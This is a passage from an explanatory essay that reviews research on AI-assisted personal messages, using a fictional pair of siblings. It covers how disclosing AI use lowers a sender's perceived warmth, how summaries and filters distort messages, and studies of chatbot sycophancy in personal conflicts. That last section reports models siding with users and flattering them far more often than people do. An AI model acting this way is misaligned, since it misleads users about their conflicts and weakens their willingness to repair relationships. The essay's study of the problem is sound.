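This has the same form as Bayes' rule for a reader who starts at fifty-fifty, although a nine-point rating is not a true probability. A score of 0.5 means a reader learns nothing from the message about whether the sender is warm or cold. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The blaming message's score rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but this rise was not statistically significant.

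In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7. This study also added messages in which he thanked the participant or bragged about the event's success.

| Message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The AI label clearly lowered John's warmth ratings for thanks and apologies, but not for brags and blame. This is evidence against a large warmth penalty for every AI-assisted message. The evidence that AI makes an unfriendly sender seem warmer is weaker, because the increases for brags and blame were both small enough to be chance. The label might also have weakened the evidence that John was cold, while his choice to use AI counted slightly against him, so that the two effects cancelled out. The label also lowered his competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09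 across all the messages.

When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, about half of the 145 reasons given were that he needed help finding the right words, and only 9 were that he didn't care about the recipient. Readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment judged the sender, Alex, more harshly. One called Alex lazy and insincere, and another would have been hurt that Alex hadn't taken the time to say thank you. This may be because Alex wrote none of the message, while John had help with parts of his. Zhu and Molnar also cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which AI made apologies seem less sincere, though the effect was smaller when it had only translated them or corrected the grammar.

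For Ana, this suggests that a label would make a gentle message count for less, and might do the same for a harsh one. If Ben learned that the assistant had supplied the line about dropping everything, he might put some of the blame on the software. Khadpe and colleagues connect their results to an earlier finding that people held a sender less responsible for a conversation that went badly when they knew AI was involved.

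### A null result, and how the designs differ

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (Diamond, 2024) seems to contradict the other studies. Diamond showed 26 people 18 short texts on subjects such as television, gossip and plans to meet. Each text was randomly labeled as written with AI help, labeled as written without it, or left unlabeled. Participants rated each text from 0 to 10 on tone, clarity and how well it conveyed the writer's intent. Texts with the AI label scored 0.06 points lower on tone, 0.33 on clarity and 0.29 on intent than those with the no-AI label, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

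The title of the paper is stronger than its evidence. With so few participants, there could be no true drop in clarity or one as large as 0.8 points, and Diamond acknowledges that an effect may exist. Most of the participants were university students in science and technology, who may be unusually comfortable with AI. Diamond also asked them about the text, not its sender. Ben could find an apology clear and warm and still think less of Ana for not writing it. A text about a television show gives him little reason to wonder whether she cares about him. So the result is compatible with the other findings, and suggests at most that a label matters less for everyday chat.

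| Study | Sender | How recipients learned about AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohenstein and colleagues | Real stranger in a live chat | They could only guess | Actual use raised ratings, suspicion went with lower ones |
| Liu and colleagues | Imagined friend | The scenario described the help | Less perceived effort, lower satisfaction |
| Claessens and colleagues | Imagined AI user | The scenario described the use | Worse judgements, mostly for personal tasks |
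| Khadpe and colleagues | Imagined friend | Label on the message | Thanks and apologies seemed less warm |
| Zhu and Molnar | Imagined friend, colleague or applicant | Varied from nothing to full disclosure | Penalty only after disclosure or a reminder |
| Diamond | Unidentified texter | Label on the message | No significant change in ratings of the text |

The only real partners in the table are strangers who chatted for seven minutes. The friends are all imaginary, so there is no shared history that could outweigh one disappointing message. Ben has known Ana for decades. If he starts out 90% sure that she is sincere, then using the figures from the Bayes example, his confidence would rise to 96% after an unaided apology and 91% after an assisted one. The assisted apology would barely change his mind, but he would trust her anyway. He might still be hurt if he wanted her to put in the effort.

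Zhu and Molnar, like Khadpe and colleagues, isolated the effect of the label by showing the same text with different labels. Ana, however, has to choose between a clumsier or angrier message that is all hers and a smoother one from the assistant with an admission that she used AI. The smoother one could still be received better. Hohenstein and colleagues measured the effect of different wording, but only for brief replies with no disclosure of AI use.

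### Guilt on the sender's side

*Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, reports five experiments on heartfelt messages. Senders also felt guilty about using AI for these messages because they thought it dishonest. The guilt was stronger when the recipient was close to them and weaker when the message was never delivered.

*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes two comparisons that help explain the guilt. People felt no guilt about sending a greeting card with a printed message, but they felt as guilty when a friend had secretly written the message as when AI had. A printed card takes very little effort, so low effort cannot be the whole problem. The recipient of a secretly assisted letter also gives the sender credit for someone else's words, which doesn't happen with a printed card because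 the recipient knows the sender didn't write the verse.

These participants imagined using AI to write a whole message, and people may feel differently about real messages or smaller amounts of help. In the *PeerPen* study, whether people felt that a reply was their own depended on who had started and directed the writing, not on how much of the text the AI had supplied. By that standard, Ana has less to feel guilty about because she wrote the first draft herself. Guilt also does not always stop people from using AI. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) describes an artist's confession box in San Francisco, where one passer-by admitted to having AI write a breakup text. Hass told the reporter that experienced AI users felt just as guilty as people who had never used it.

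Senders seem to feel bad about misleading someone, while recipients seem to mind that the sender didn't make the effort. Admitting that an AI helped deals with the sender's guilt but draws the recipient's attention to the lack of effort.

### Disclosure is honest but costly

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty both for messages that AI had written entirely and for messages it had helped with. Participants thought it important to disclose AI use, yet marked messages down when the sender did so. This gives senders who want to make a good impression a reason not to disclose it.

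Zhu and Molnar's figures give a rough idea of how much admitting AI use damages a sender's reputation. Alex scores 0.43 when keeping quiet about AI and −0.94 when admitting that AI wrote everything, a loss of 1.37. If discovery hurt Alex's reputation no more than admission, hiding the AI would always protect it better. If discovery did twice as much damage, admission would be the better choice only when the chance of discovery was above one half. The chance is probably not that high, because most readers suspect nothing. It may be higher between siblings, because Ben knows how Ana writes and may see her phone when he visits.

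Recipients do seem to judge senders more harshly when they discover AI use than when the sender admits it. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people judged open AI use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. Recipients rarely get to make this comparison. Ben sees only one message, and if it doesn't admit AI use, it looks like ordinary writing. Molnar pointed out to Dolan that this also disadvantages people who can't or won't use AI, since their messages compete with polished ones that readers take for unaided work.

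If Ana told Ben that she wrote the message and had the assistant soften it, that might hurt his opinion of her less than telling him that AI wrote it, and it would be more accurate. Glikson and Asscher's result for grammar and translation suggests that it would hurt less, but the penalty that Sahebi and colleagues found for assisted messages suggests that it would still hurt somewhat. The experiments don't settle the ethical question of whether Ana owes Ben an admission even if he thinks less of her for it.

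### Whether norms may change

How much disclosing AI use hurts the sender depends on what people now think such use means, and they already view some uses more favorably. Most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees saw asking AI for relationship advice as a sign of effort and care. Many said they turned to it only when they had no other way to solve a problem. All of them used AI in this way themselves, so they may have judged it generously. In the ABC News story, Claessens and the artist behind the confession box suggest exceptions for people with dyslexia and for couples who do not share a native language. In such cases the assistant removes an obstacle to expressing a feeling, and poor wording would have been unreliable evidence about the sender anyway.

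The penalty could also shrink once everyone uses AI. Diamond describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues using Airbnb host profiles. People who believed AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as people who believed humans had written them all. Trust in the AI-written profiles fell only when people saw a mixture of the two. A label that applies to every host doesn't single anyone out, but the result may not extend from room advertisements to personal messages, such as an apology between siblings.

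A smaller penalty would make disclosure easier, but it would not restore what recipients used to learn from the sender's effort. Ben could stop minding the assistant and still be only 53% sure that Ana was sorry. People may come to treat assisted messages like printed greeting cards, which they send and receive without embarrassment but don't take as proof of deep thought. With cards, they look for the line added by hand. Ben might similarly come to rely more on a phone call, or on a detail that only Ana would remember.

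## How filtering and summarising change what the reader sees

An assistant can also change what Ana receives. Software on her side may hide Ben's message, move it up or down a list, shorten it, reword it, or control when she is notified. These steps can save her time or distress, but each can also remove something Ben wanted her to see. There is very little direct evidence about how this affects relationships. Researchers know more about how often summaries distort a text and what people want from summaries.

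### From Ben's message to Ana's screen

The assistant first selects which texts to show. When it held back three of Ben's nine texts, Ana missed both the insults and his line about dreading the phone call. Even with a read receipt, Ben might learn only that she opened the chat, not how much of it she read.

The assistant then ranks what is left. Apple's mail app moves time-sensitive messages, such as an invitation with a deadline that day, to the top of the inbox, and Apple's devices put priority notifications above the others. Ranking doesn't delete any messages, but Ana may stop reading before she reaches the bottom. Ben can't know where his message appears, which depends partly on who else wrote to her that day.

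If the assistant compresses the six remaining texts into one sentence, Ana loses their order, their repetitions and most of their detail. She can't see that Ben raised the care home once and their mother's loneliness four times. Android Authority's *Apple's notification summaries are the worst game of telephone ever* (2025) criticises Apple for trying to fit what may be dozens of messages into a single sentence. Its reviewer often returned to a stack of unread group messages and had looked forward to the summaries.

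A summary will often rephrase Ben instead of quoting his most important sentence, as when it dropped his "maybe" about the care home. Ana may later remember the new wording as what he said, and he can discover the mistake only if she repeats it to him.

Finally, the phone may or may not notify her, a choice that often comes before she sees anything else. Apple's Reduce Interruptions setting shows only notifications that might need immediate attention (Apple's example is a text about an early pickup from daycare) and silences the rest. A text from Ben saying he keeps thinking about the kitchen floor has no deadline, so she might not see it for hours. He would notice only a slow reply, which he could easily take for anger.

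### What the other person can find out

WhatsApp can summarise the unread messages in a chat. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) describes this as a way to get an idea of what is happening before reading the details. The feature is off by default, and WhatsApp says neither it nor its parent company, Meta, can see the messages or the summaries. Nobody else in the chat can see that a person has used it.

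WhatsApp says this secrecy protects the user, and it does. Ana may not want a group of relatives to know that she skipped their conversation. But it also keeps Ben from knowing that she is replying to a summary.

Ben does have one way to object in advance. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting turns off some AI features for a whole chat. According to *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* (2025), an article from the digital rights group EFF, anyone in a chat can switch the setting on, and by default anyone can switch it off again. In a group, an administrator can reserve that choice for administrators. So Ben could ask for a chat without AI summaries, but Ana could switch the setting off, or take screenshots, which it doesn't prevent, and give them to another assistant.

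### Apple's withdrawn news summaries

Apple's problems with news summaries show how much easier it is to correct an error when the original writer can see it. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) reports that Apple promised clearer labels after its software produced inaccurate summaries of BBC News headlines. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple then temporarily disabled summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple also added a warning about errors and put the remaining summaries in italics.

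News summaries returned in iOS 26 with a red warning at setup. 9to5Mac reports that each summary also had a line under it identifying it as written by Apple Intelligence. In a test version of iOS 26, 9to5Mac found that summaries from other kinds of apps were marked only by italics. Someone who didn't know what the italics meant could easily mistake a summary of their brother's texts for his own words.

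The BBC had many readers who could compare its headlines with the summaries, and enough influence to get an answer from Apple. But Ben never sees Ana's lock screen. If her phone summarises his message wrongly, the error affects one conversation, and they may never trace it to the software.

### How often summaries change the tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models changed the sentiment of Amazon product reviews and broadcast news interviews when summarising them. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average, and the study counted each difference as a change of framing.

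They also checked whether summaries relied too much on the beginning of a text. They split each original into thirds and used software to score each third's similarity to the summary. In 10.12% of cases, the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third. This matters for someone like Ben, who tends to start with a complaint and say what is worrying him later.

A summary can change a text's framing without being wrong. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a customer who praises a tablet's price, apps and speed, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-3.5's summary kept some of the praise, most of the complaints and the decision, but left out that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary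 negative, but many people would call that summary fair. Ben's texts are similarly mixed, and a summary that gave only his conclusion would leave out his reluctance.

Some of the measured changes may also be labelling mistakes. On 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's label matched the customer's own star rating, grouped as positive, neutral or negative, 92% of the time. If a labeller with that accuracy judged the same text twice and its mistakes were independent, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time. The real rate of false changes is probably lower, because a labeller that gets a review wrong will often get its summary wrong in the same way. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that it never compared the models with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they can't tell from their results whether models or people are worse.

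The models are old or small by the standards of 2026, and today's best assistants may do better. But in the study, larger models were not always more accurate. Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the open models, changed the framing of 42% of the news interviews, compared with 22% for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Instructions didn't help much either. When the researchers told Llama-3-8B to be unbiased, cover the whole text and keep its sentiment, it changed the framing of 15.2% of reviews, up from 14.5%. The share of summaries that relied heavily on the beginning of the text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

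### What a changed summary does to a reader

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of framing affects decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. The researchers chose summaries that had turned a negative or neutral review into a positive one. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. After reading a summary, they were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

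The paper calls this a 32% increase, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means buying became about 62% more likely. The effect is large, but it applies only to a rare kind of error. In the earlier version of the paper, only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a negative or neutral review positive. The most common change made positive reviews neutral, which might put buyers off, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also compared misleading summaries with full reviews, not with accurate summaries, so some of the difference could come from reading a shorter text.

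The experiment does show that a summary can mislead readers when it reverses the tone of the original. Unlike a shopper, Ana knows Ben and can ask him what he meant. But she also has a quarrel on her mind. If the summary makes him sound more hostile than he was, it will fit what she already believes, and she'll have little reason to scroll up.

### What people want from a summary

People who try notification summaries may soon stop using them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Overwhelmed to Overview*, released NotiSummary, an Android app that sent a phone's notifications to GPT-3.5 and returned a short summary. Of the 79 adults whose use they analysed, most of them men in Taiwan, 72% stopped within three days. Half received no more than two summaries. Some of those who stopped early may have had too little to summarise, since more than a third of the summaries this group requested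 covered five notifications or fewer.

Users could also write their own instructions, and 17 did. The most common request was to include or leave out certain apps or topics. One person wanted to ignore messages about a video game, and others wanted to see each message's sender or sentiment. Three of the five people who wrote instructions and stayed past the third day had revised them repeatedly, so getting a useful summary may take more work than most people will put in.

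Chen and colleagues then interviewed 20 people who had used the app for at least a week. The interviewees wanted summaries when messages had piled up, when they were tired or had only a short break, and when a single message was very long. They mainly wanted to see anything urgent, any task they had to do, and anything of personal or public importance. For a routine notification, they only needed to know that it had arrived, but for other messages they wanted the topic or the main conclusion.

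These wishes are sensible for a day's notifications, but they could serve Ana badly in a quarrel. The summary would probably include Ben's offer to come for two weeks in August, because it has a date. His fear of the phone call has no deadline and requires nothing of her, so the software would include it only if it recognised the fear as personally important. The summary could match her instructions exactly and still omit the sentence most likely to change her mind about him.

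One participant said that after an afternoon away from the phone, the pile of notifications was so discouraging that they deleted everything and forgot to reply. With a summary, they could read that and then clear the rest. This is better than reading nothing, but the summary then replaces the messages, whereas WhatsApp suggests it should introduce them.

### Two versions of one conversation

People who read a summary can usually still read the original messages. In the system that Aoyama and colleagues propose, Alice and Bob each chat with an agent standing in for the other, so neither can go back and check the other's own words.

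The designer chooses what the agents pass on and how they deliver it to suit the goal. For a lively chat, the agents would leave out how strongly each person felt, deliver everything with the same high enthusiasm, and overreact to whatever the human says. For a focused discussion, they would pass on only what is relevant and deliberately reply slowly. They could also treat Alice and Bob differently. Aoyama and colleagues call these changes "modulation" rather than error, because the system isn't meant to transmit every message accurately.

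The idea is most attractive when people could hardly talk otherwise, for example because they share no language. For Ana and Ben, it would remove the last common record of their argument. If Ben wrote that he couldn't go on like this, his stand-in might tell Ana two days later, in a friendly tone, that he was finding the situation difficult. If they later disagreed about what he had said, each could produce a different transcript as evidence. Their conversation might stay calm, but it may not settle much because they have read different things.

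### When the filter learns from replies

Filters can also adapt to what the user does. If an assistant shows Ana more from the people she answers, it may treat replies that its own filtering helped produce as evidence of what she wants.

Suppose Ana has two friends, Carla and Dev, whom she likes equally. Both write more than she can read, so the assistant shows her 200 of their messages a week. In the first week, 60% happen to be Carla's, perhaps because Dev was travelling. Ana replies to half of what she sees from each friend. The assistant then sets each friend's share for the next week in proportion to the square of the replies they received. If *s* is Carla's current share, her next share is

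*s*² / (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²).

Starting from 0.60, this gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Carla's share then rises to 84% and 96%.

| Week | Carla's messages shown | Dev's messages shown | Replies to Carla | Replies to Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 138 | 62 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | 167 | 33 | 84 | 16 |
| 4 | 192 | 8 | 96 | 4 |

By the fourth week, the record contains 96 replies to Carla and 4 to Dev. The filter produced this difference, as Ana has treated them exactly alike throughout. But the record looks like a strong preference for Carla, and Dev knows only that Ana has stopped answering him.

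The rule is invented, and the result depends on the squaring, which represents any method that gives the leader a more than proportional share. If shares were proportional to replies, Carla would stay at 60% indefinitely, so the filter would neither increase nor correct the chance imbalance from the first week. A better rule would divide replies by messages shown. Both friends would then have a rate of 50% and return to equal shares.

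That correction works best early. In week four the assistant has only eight of Dev's messages to judge by, and even if Ana is as likely as ever to answer each one, there is about a one in seven chance that she answers two or fewer. To learn whether she still wants to hear from him, the assistant would have to keep showing her some messages it predicts she will ignore. Ana can also overrule a filter if it lets her, as Apple's Reduce Interruptions setting does by always letting through notifications the user has specifically allowed. But she would first have to notice that Dev seemed to have gone quiet and suspect that the software was the reason.

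After a few months, the false record could become true. Dev might write less because he gets so few answers, while Ana follows Carla's news every day and grows closer to her. If someone then asked Ana which friend she would rather hear from, she might sincerely say Carla. This would be preference shaping, even though nobody had trained the assistant to change what she wants.

### When filtering is worth it

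The evidence on summaries comes from shoppers and from people sorting their own notifications, not from pairs of people who write to each other. It is still unclear whether filtering makes siblings misunderstand each other more often or just spares them some distress. An experiment could randomly choose one person in each of several hundred pairs to receive summaries, then after some months ask both people what they thought the other had said and how close they felt.

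Filtering abusive messages can be justified before that experiment is done. If a former partner sent Ana forty insults a night, she would have no duty to read them, and a filter could spare her the distress. It would also be better if the sender didn't know about the filter, because a notice that a message had been blocked might provoke him or help him get around it. The assistant should still keep the originals, because Ana might need to show threats to the police.

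The volume of messages is also a good reason to filter and summarise. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research linking too many notifications to stress and anxiety, and finding that people feel less interrupted and less anxious when notifications arrive in batches. It is fair to compare a summary with what the person would otherwise have done, which may be to skim a few messages and dismiss the rest. An imperfect summary that reports Ben's offer for August is better than a thread the person never reads.

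Ben's three hostile texts are a harder case because in one of them he also admits that he is afraid of another fall. The assistant could tell Ana that it is holding three angry messages and that Ben mentions this fear in one of them. She could then decide whether to read them that night or in the morning.

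## Advice about other people and conflicts

Even if Ana writes every word to Ben herself, her view of him may come from the assistant. Suppose he texts that he can't make the 14th. She pastes his text into the chat and adds that he has now cancelled three times, and the assistant again suggests that he is avoiding the problem and that she should be firm. Ben finds her next message cold and replies with one line. If Ana pastes that in too, it looks like more evidence that he is avoiding her.

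### What one side leaves out

The assistant could get Ben wrong here even if it reasoned perfectly and had no tendency to please Ana, because it has only the facts she supplies. Suppose that at the start it is equally likely that Ben is avoiding the problem and that he can't get away at weekends. Suppose also that each cancelled visit is 1.5 times as likely if he is avoiding it. After three cancellations, the odds of avoidance are

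1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 to 1, or about 77%.

But Ben has also offered to come for two weeks in August. If someone who is merely busy at weekends is six times as likely to make that offer, the odds fall to 3.4 / 6 ≈ 0.57 to 1, or 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one missing fact can reverse the conclusion. Ana may have left the offer out only because she was thinking about the 14th.

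An assistant could correct this mistake by asking what else Ben had offered. Sycophancy is a separate problem, because a sycophantic assistant could read the whole thread and still take Ana's side.

### How often AI systems side with the user

The main evidence on sycophancy in personal conflicts comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*). Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng took up the subject after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts.

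Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of prompts to 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. The first set contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent documents. Another language model judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

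On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, since people affirmed none of the Reddit posters and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On the general requests, people affirmed 39% of actions. The models' rate was 48% higher, which would be about 87% if that figure is also in percentage points. The models affirmed 51% of the Reddit posters and 47% of the harmful statements.

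The rates for general requests and harmful statements exclude replies that didn't clearly take a side, and the median model took one only 885 times on the general requests. For the Reddit figure, Cheng and colleagues selected only posts that the forum had condemned, so a model that chose sides at random would have affirmed half of them. The 51% rate could therefore reflect either a bias toward the user or poor judgement. The general requests are better evidence of bias, because people affirmed some of those actions and the models affirmed far more.

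### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

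In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model in an eight-round chat. A random half got a model that took their side about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the others got one that did not take their side. Everyone then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were after a sycophantic reply than after a non-sycophantic one.

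| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, the live chat raised people's sense of being right by 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. The effects were smaller than for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own. Nobody had judged who was at fault in those real conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right. Someone like Ana, who does most of the caring, might apologise too readily.

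These two ratings depended on whether the reply took the participant's side. Neither the reply's tone nor its supposed author changed them significantly. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

People nevertheless rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest. In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. This is a problem for Wan and Hwang's interviewees, who turned to AI because they thought it was neutral.

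### Intentions and later behaviour

All these ratings record what people felt or intended just after reading a reply or finishing a chat. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who received agreement. But writing a letter for an experiment is much easier than apologising to a brother. People also cool down, or talk to someone else, before they act. The experiments don't show how many relationships went unrepaired.

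They also can't show whether agreement made people less conciliatory or criticism made them more so. If willingness to apologise averages 4 after agreement and 5 after criticism, agreement might have lowered it from 5, or criticism might have raised it from 4. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral reply for comparison. They had found that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

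*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the *Science* study, did compare sycophantic AI with a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people who had a single conversation about a conflict, those who talked to the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This weakens the claim that agreement alone turns people against each other, although blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from wanting to apologise. The two groups may also have received much the same message if people read neutrality as approval.

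Their longest experiment assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Over three weeks, those with an AI had 12 sessions discussing personal matters where simple agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, but they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. These changes in attitude are small, but they appeared within three weeks and in people's lives outside the experiment. It is unknown whether anyone's relationship got worse, because only one person in each relationship took part.

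### Tests of newer models

Later models are still sycophantic, but how much depends on the model and how people access it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the consumer apps and the developer interface, which most researchers use. The apps were generally more sycophantic. In the largest gap, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high in the app, which would raise a 50% rate to 88%. Ana uses an app, so most published tests may understate the sycophancy she encounters.

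To address the coin-toss problem, Klem and Peters presented each of 1,000 conflicts from both sides and asked the model only whether the writer was at fault. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the flipped version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out. A model answering at random would find neither person at fault in 25% of conflicts. DeepSeek did so in 43% through the app and 82.3% through the developer interface, the reverse of the usual pattern.

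Some of these double verdicts may come from one-sided information. Only the mother's version calls the night out "much-needed", and a model that relies on the account it is given could find neither person at fault. Whatever the cause, if Ben also had an assistant, he and Ana could each be told that they had done nothing wrong.

Assistants may agree with users more as a conversation continues. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,400 prompts about romantic problems, following each reply with "Are you sure?" In their second replies, both models were more likely to accept the user's premises and to take the user's side morally, though the increase in moral siding was much smaller for Gemini. Phrasing the prompt as a question, a statement or a command made no consistent difference. The finding about premises is less certain, because the AI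 judge's scores for it sometimes differed from the researchers' by more than 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares ten models on real-world conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most. Many of the models gave more validation in personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. An assistant that is fairly frank about Ana's manager may therefore be less frank about her brother.

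These scores may partly measure politeness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) analyses replies from GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and other models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. It finds that common measures of sycophancy rise and fall with receptiveness, a conversational style that includes hedging and acknowledging another person's view. If the assistant tells Ana that she sounds exhausted, and then that she is being unfair to Ben, the first statement could count as validation even though the assistant disagrees with her overall. Receptiveness might explain part of the difference between apps and developer interfaces, since companies often design apps to sound warm. It doesn't explain the double verdicts, because they contain no tone.

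### When an outside reading helps

Wan and Hwang interviewed 16 women and 10 men. About half said taking strategic advice from AI had little or no effect on their relationships, and the other half said it had helped. Several reported the AI had shown them the other person's side.

Richard, a blind participant, wanted to attend his grandfather's funeral, but his parents wouldn't let him. He believed they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they might be afraid that grief would overwhelm him and that he would be unsafe in a crowd. This made him more willing to talk to them, and he said it brought the family closer. Another participant, Coco, had lost all her money in a scam and felt that her parents blamed her. The AI suggested that they were worried. She later told them how she felt, and they were understanding.

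In both cases the AI was guessing at motives from one side of the story, just as it did with Ben. But a charitable guess encourages people to talk, and talking can show whether the guess was right. If the assistant tells Ana that Ben sounds frightened and she rings him, he can tell her that he isn't. If it tells her that he is evading her and she stops asking, she may never find out whether that was true. Someone whose partner controls their money or threatens them, though, could come to harm if an assistant keeps finding kind explanations for the partner's behaviour. A few of Wan and Hwang's participants also thought that AI's tendency to avoid conflict might hide deeper problems in a relationship.

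The interviews can't show how often AI advice helps. Wan and Hwang recruited people who already used AI this way, partly through social media and personal referrals, and did not interview the parents and partners. People who got bad advice may have stopped using AI, or may not know the advice was bad. Participants who felt that AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time, often because they had learned to handle similar situations themselves. This counts against simple dependence. Those who saw little effect were more likely to keep using it, for help with a particular conversation or for comfort.

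Some users also try to guard against bad advice. Tseng and Liang (2026), in *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, collected 90 prompts from 25 people who use AI for advice on sex, dating and relationships, and interviewed 17 people about their use. They describe users who see sycophancy and overreliance as risks and adopt prompting tactics based on their own theories of how AI works. Ana could similarly describe the quarrel as one between two strangers, or ask for the best case Ben could make. Either might reduce the assistant's bias toward her, but she would still have to remember the offer for August.

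### Friends take sides too

Ana might ask a friend instead of an assistant, but the friend would probably take her side too. One of Wan and Hwang's participants complained that her female friends almost always conclude that "the guy's just not good". Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University made a related objection to the *Science* paper in a letter to the journal, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). According to the excerpts in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not show how people behave in real life, where they flatter each other too. Meng also warned that less sycophantic systems might seem less empathetic.

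In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues answered that the right comparison depends on what people expect from AI. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. A second comparison, with paid online workers, gave similar results. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than strangers do.

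That is a fair answer if Ana wants to know who is being unreasonable. If she wants comfort after a bad day, a friend is the better comparison, and she may need agreement. But a friend and an assistant also differ in other ways that the objection leaves out.

Suppose Ana's friend Carla has known both siblings since school. Carla probably knows more about Ben than the assistant does. She may remember that he drove through the night when their mother fell, which Ana would never think to type. But Ana may tell the assistant more about herself than she tells Carla. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* points out that a chatbot gives people a low-stakes place to say things that feel too exposed with friends or family. Ana might admit to the assistant that she sometimes resents her mother, which could improve its advice.

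Carla also has to live with the results of her advice. If she urges Ana to cut Ben off and the family falls apart, she will hear about it for years and may have to face him at the next birthday. This gives her reason to be careful, but also to keep quiet, since telling Ana that she is wrong could end the friendship. An assistant has no friendship to lose and could in principle disagree more freely, but users prefer agreement, which gives its developer a reason to make it agreeable.

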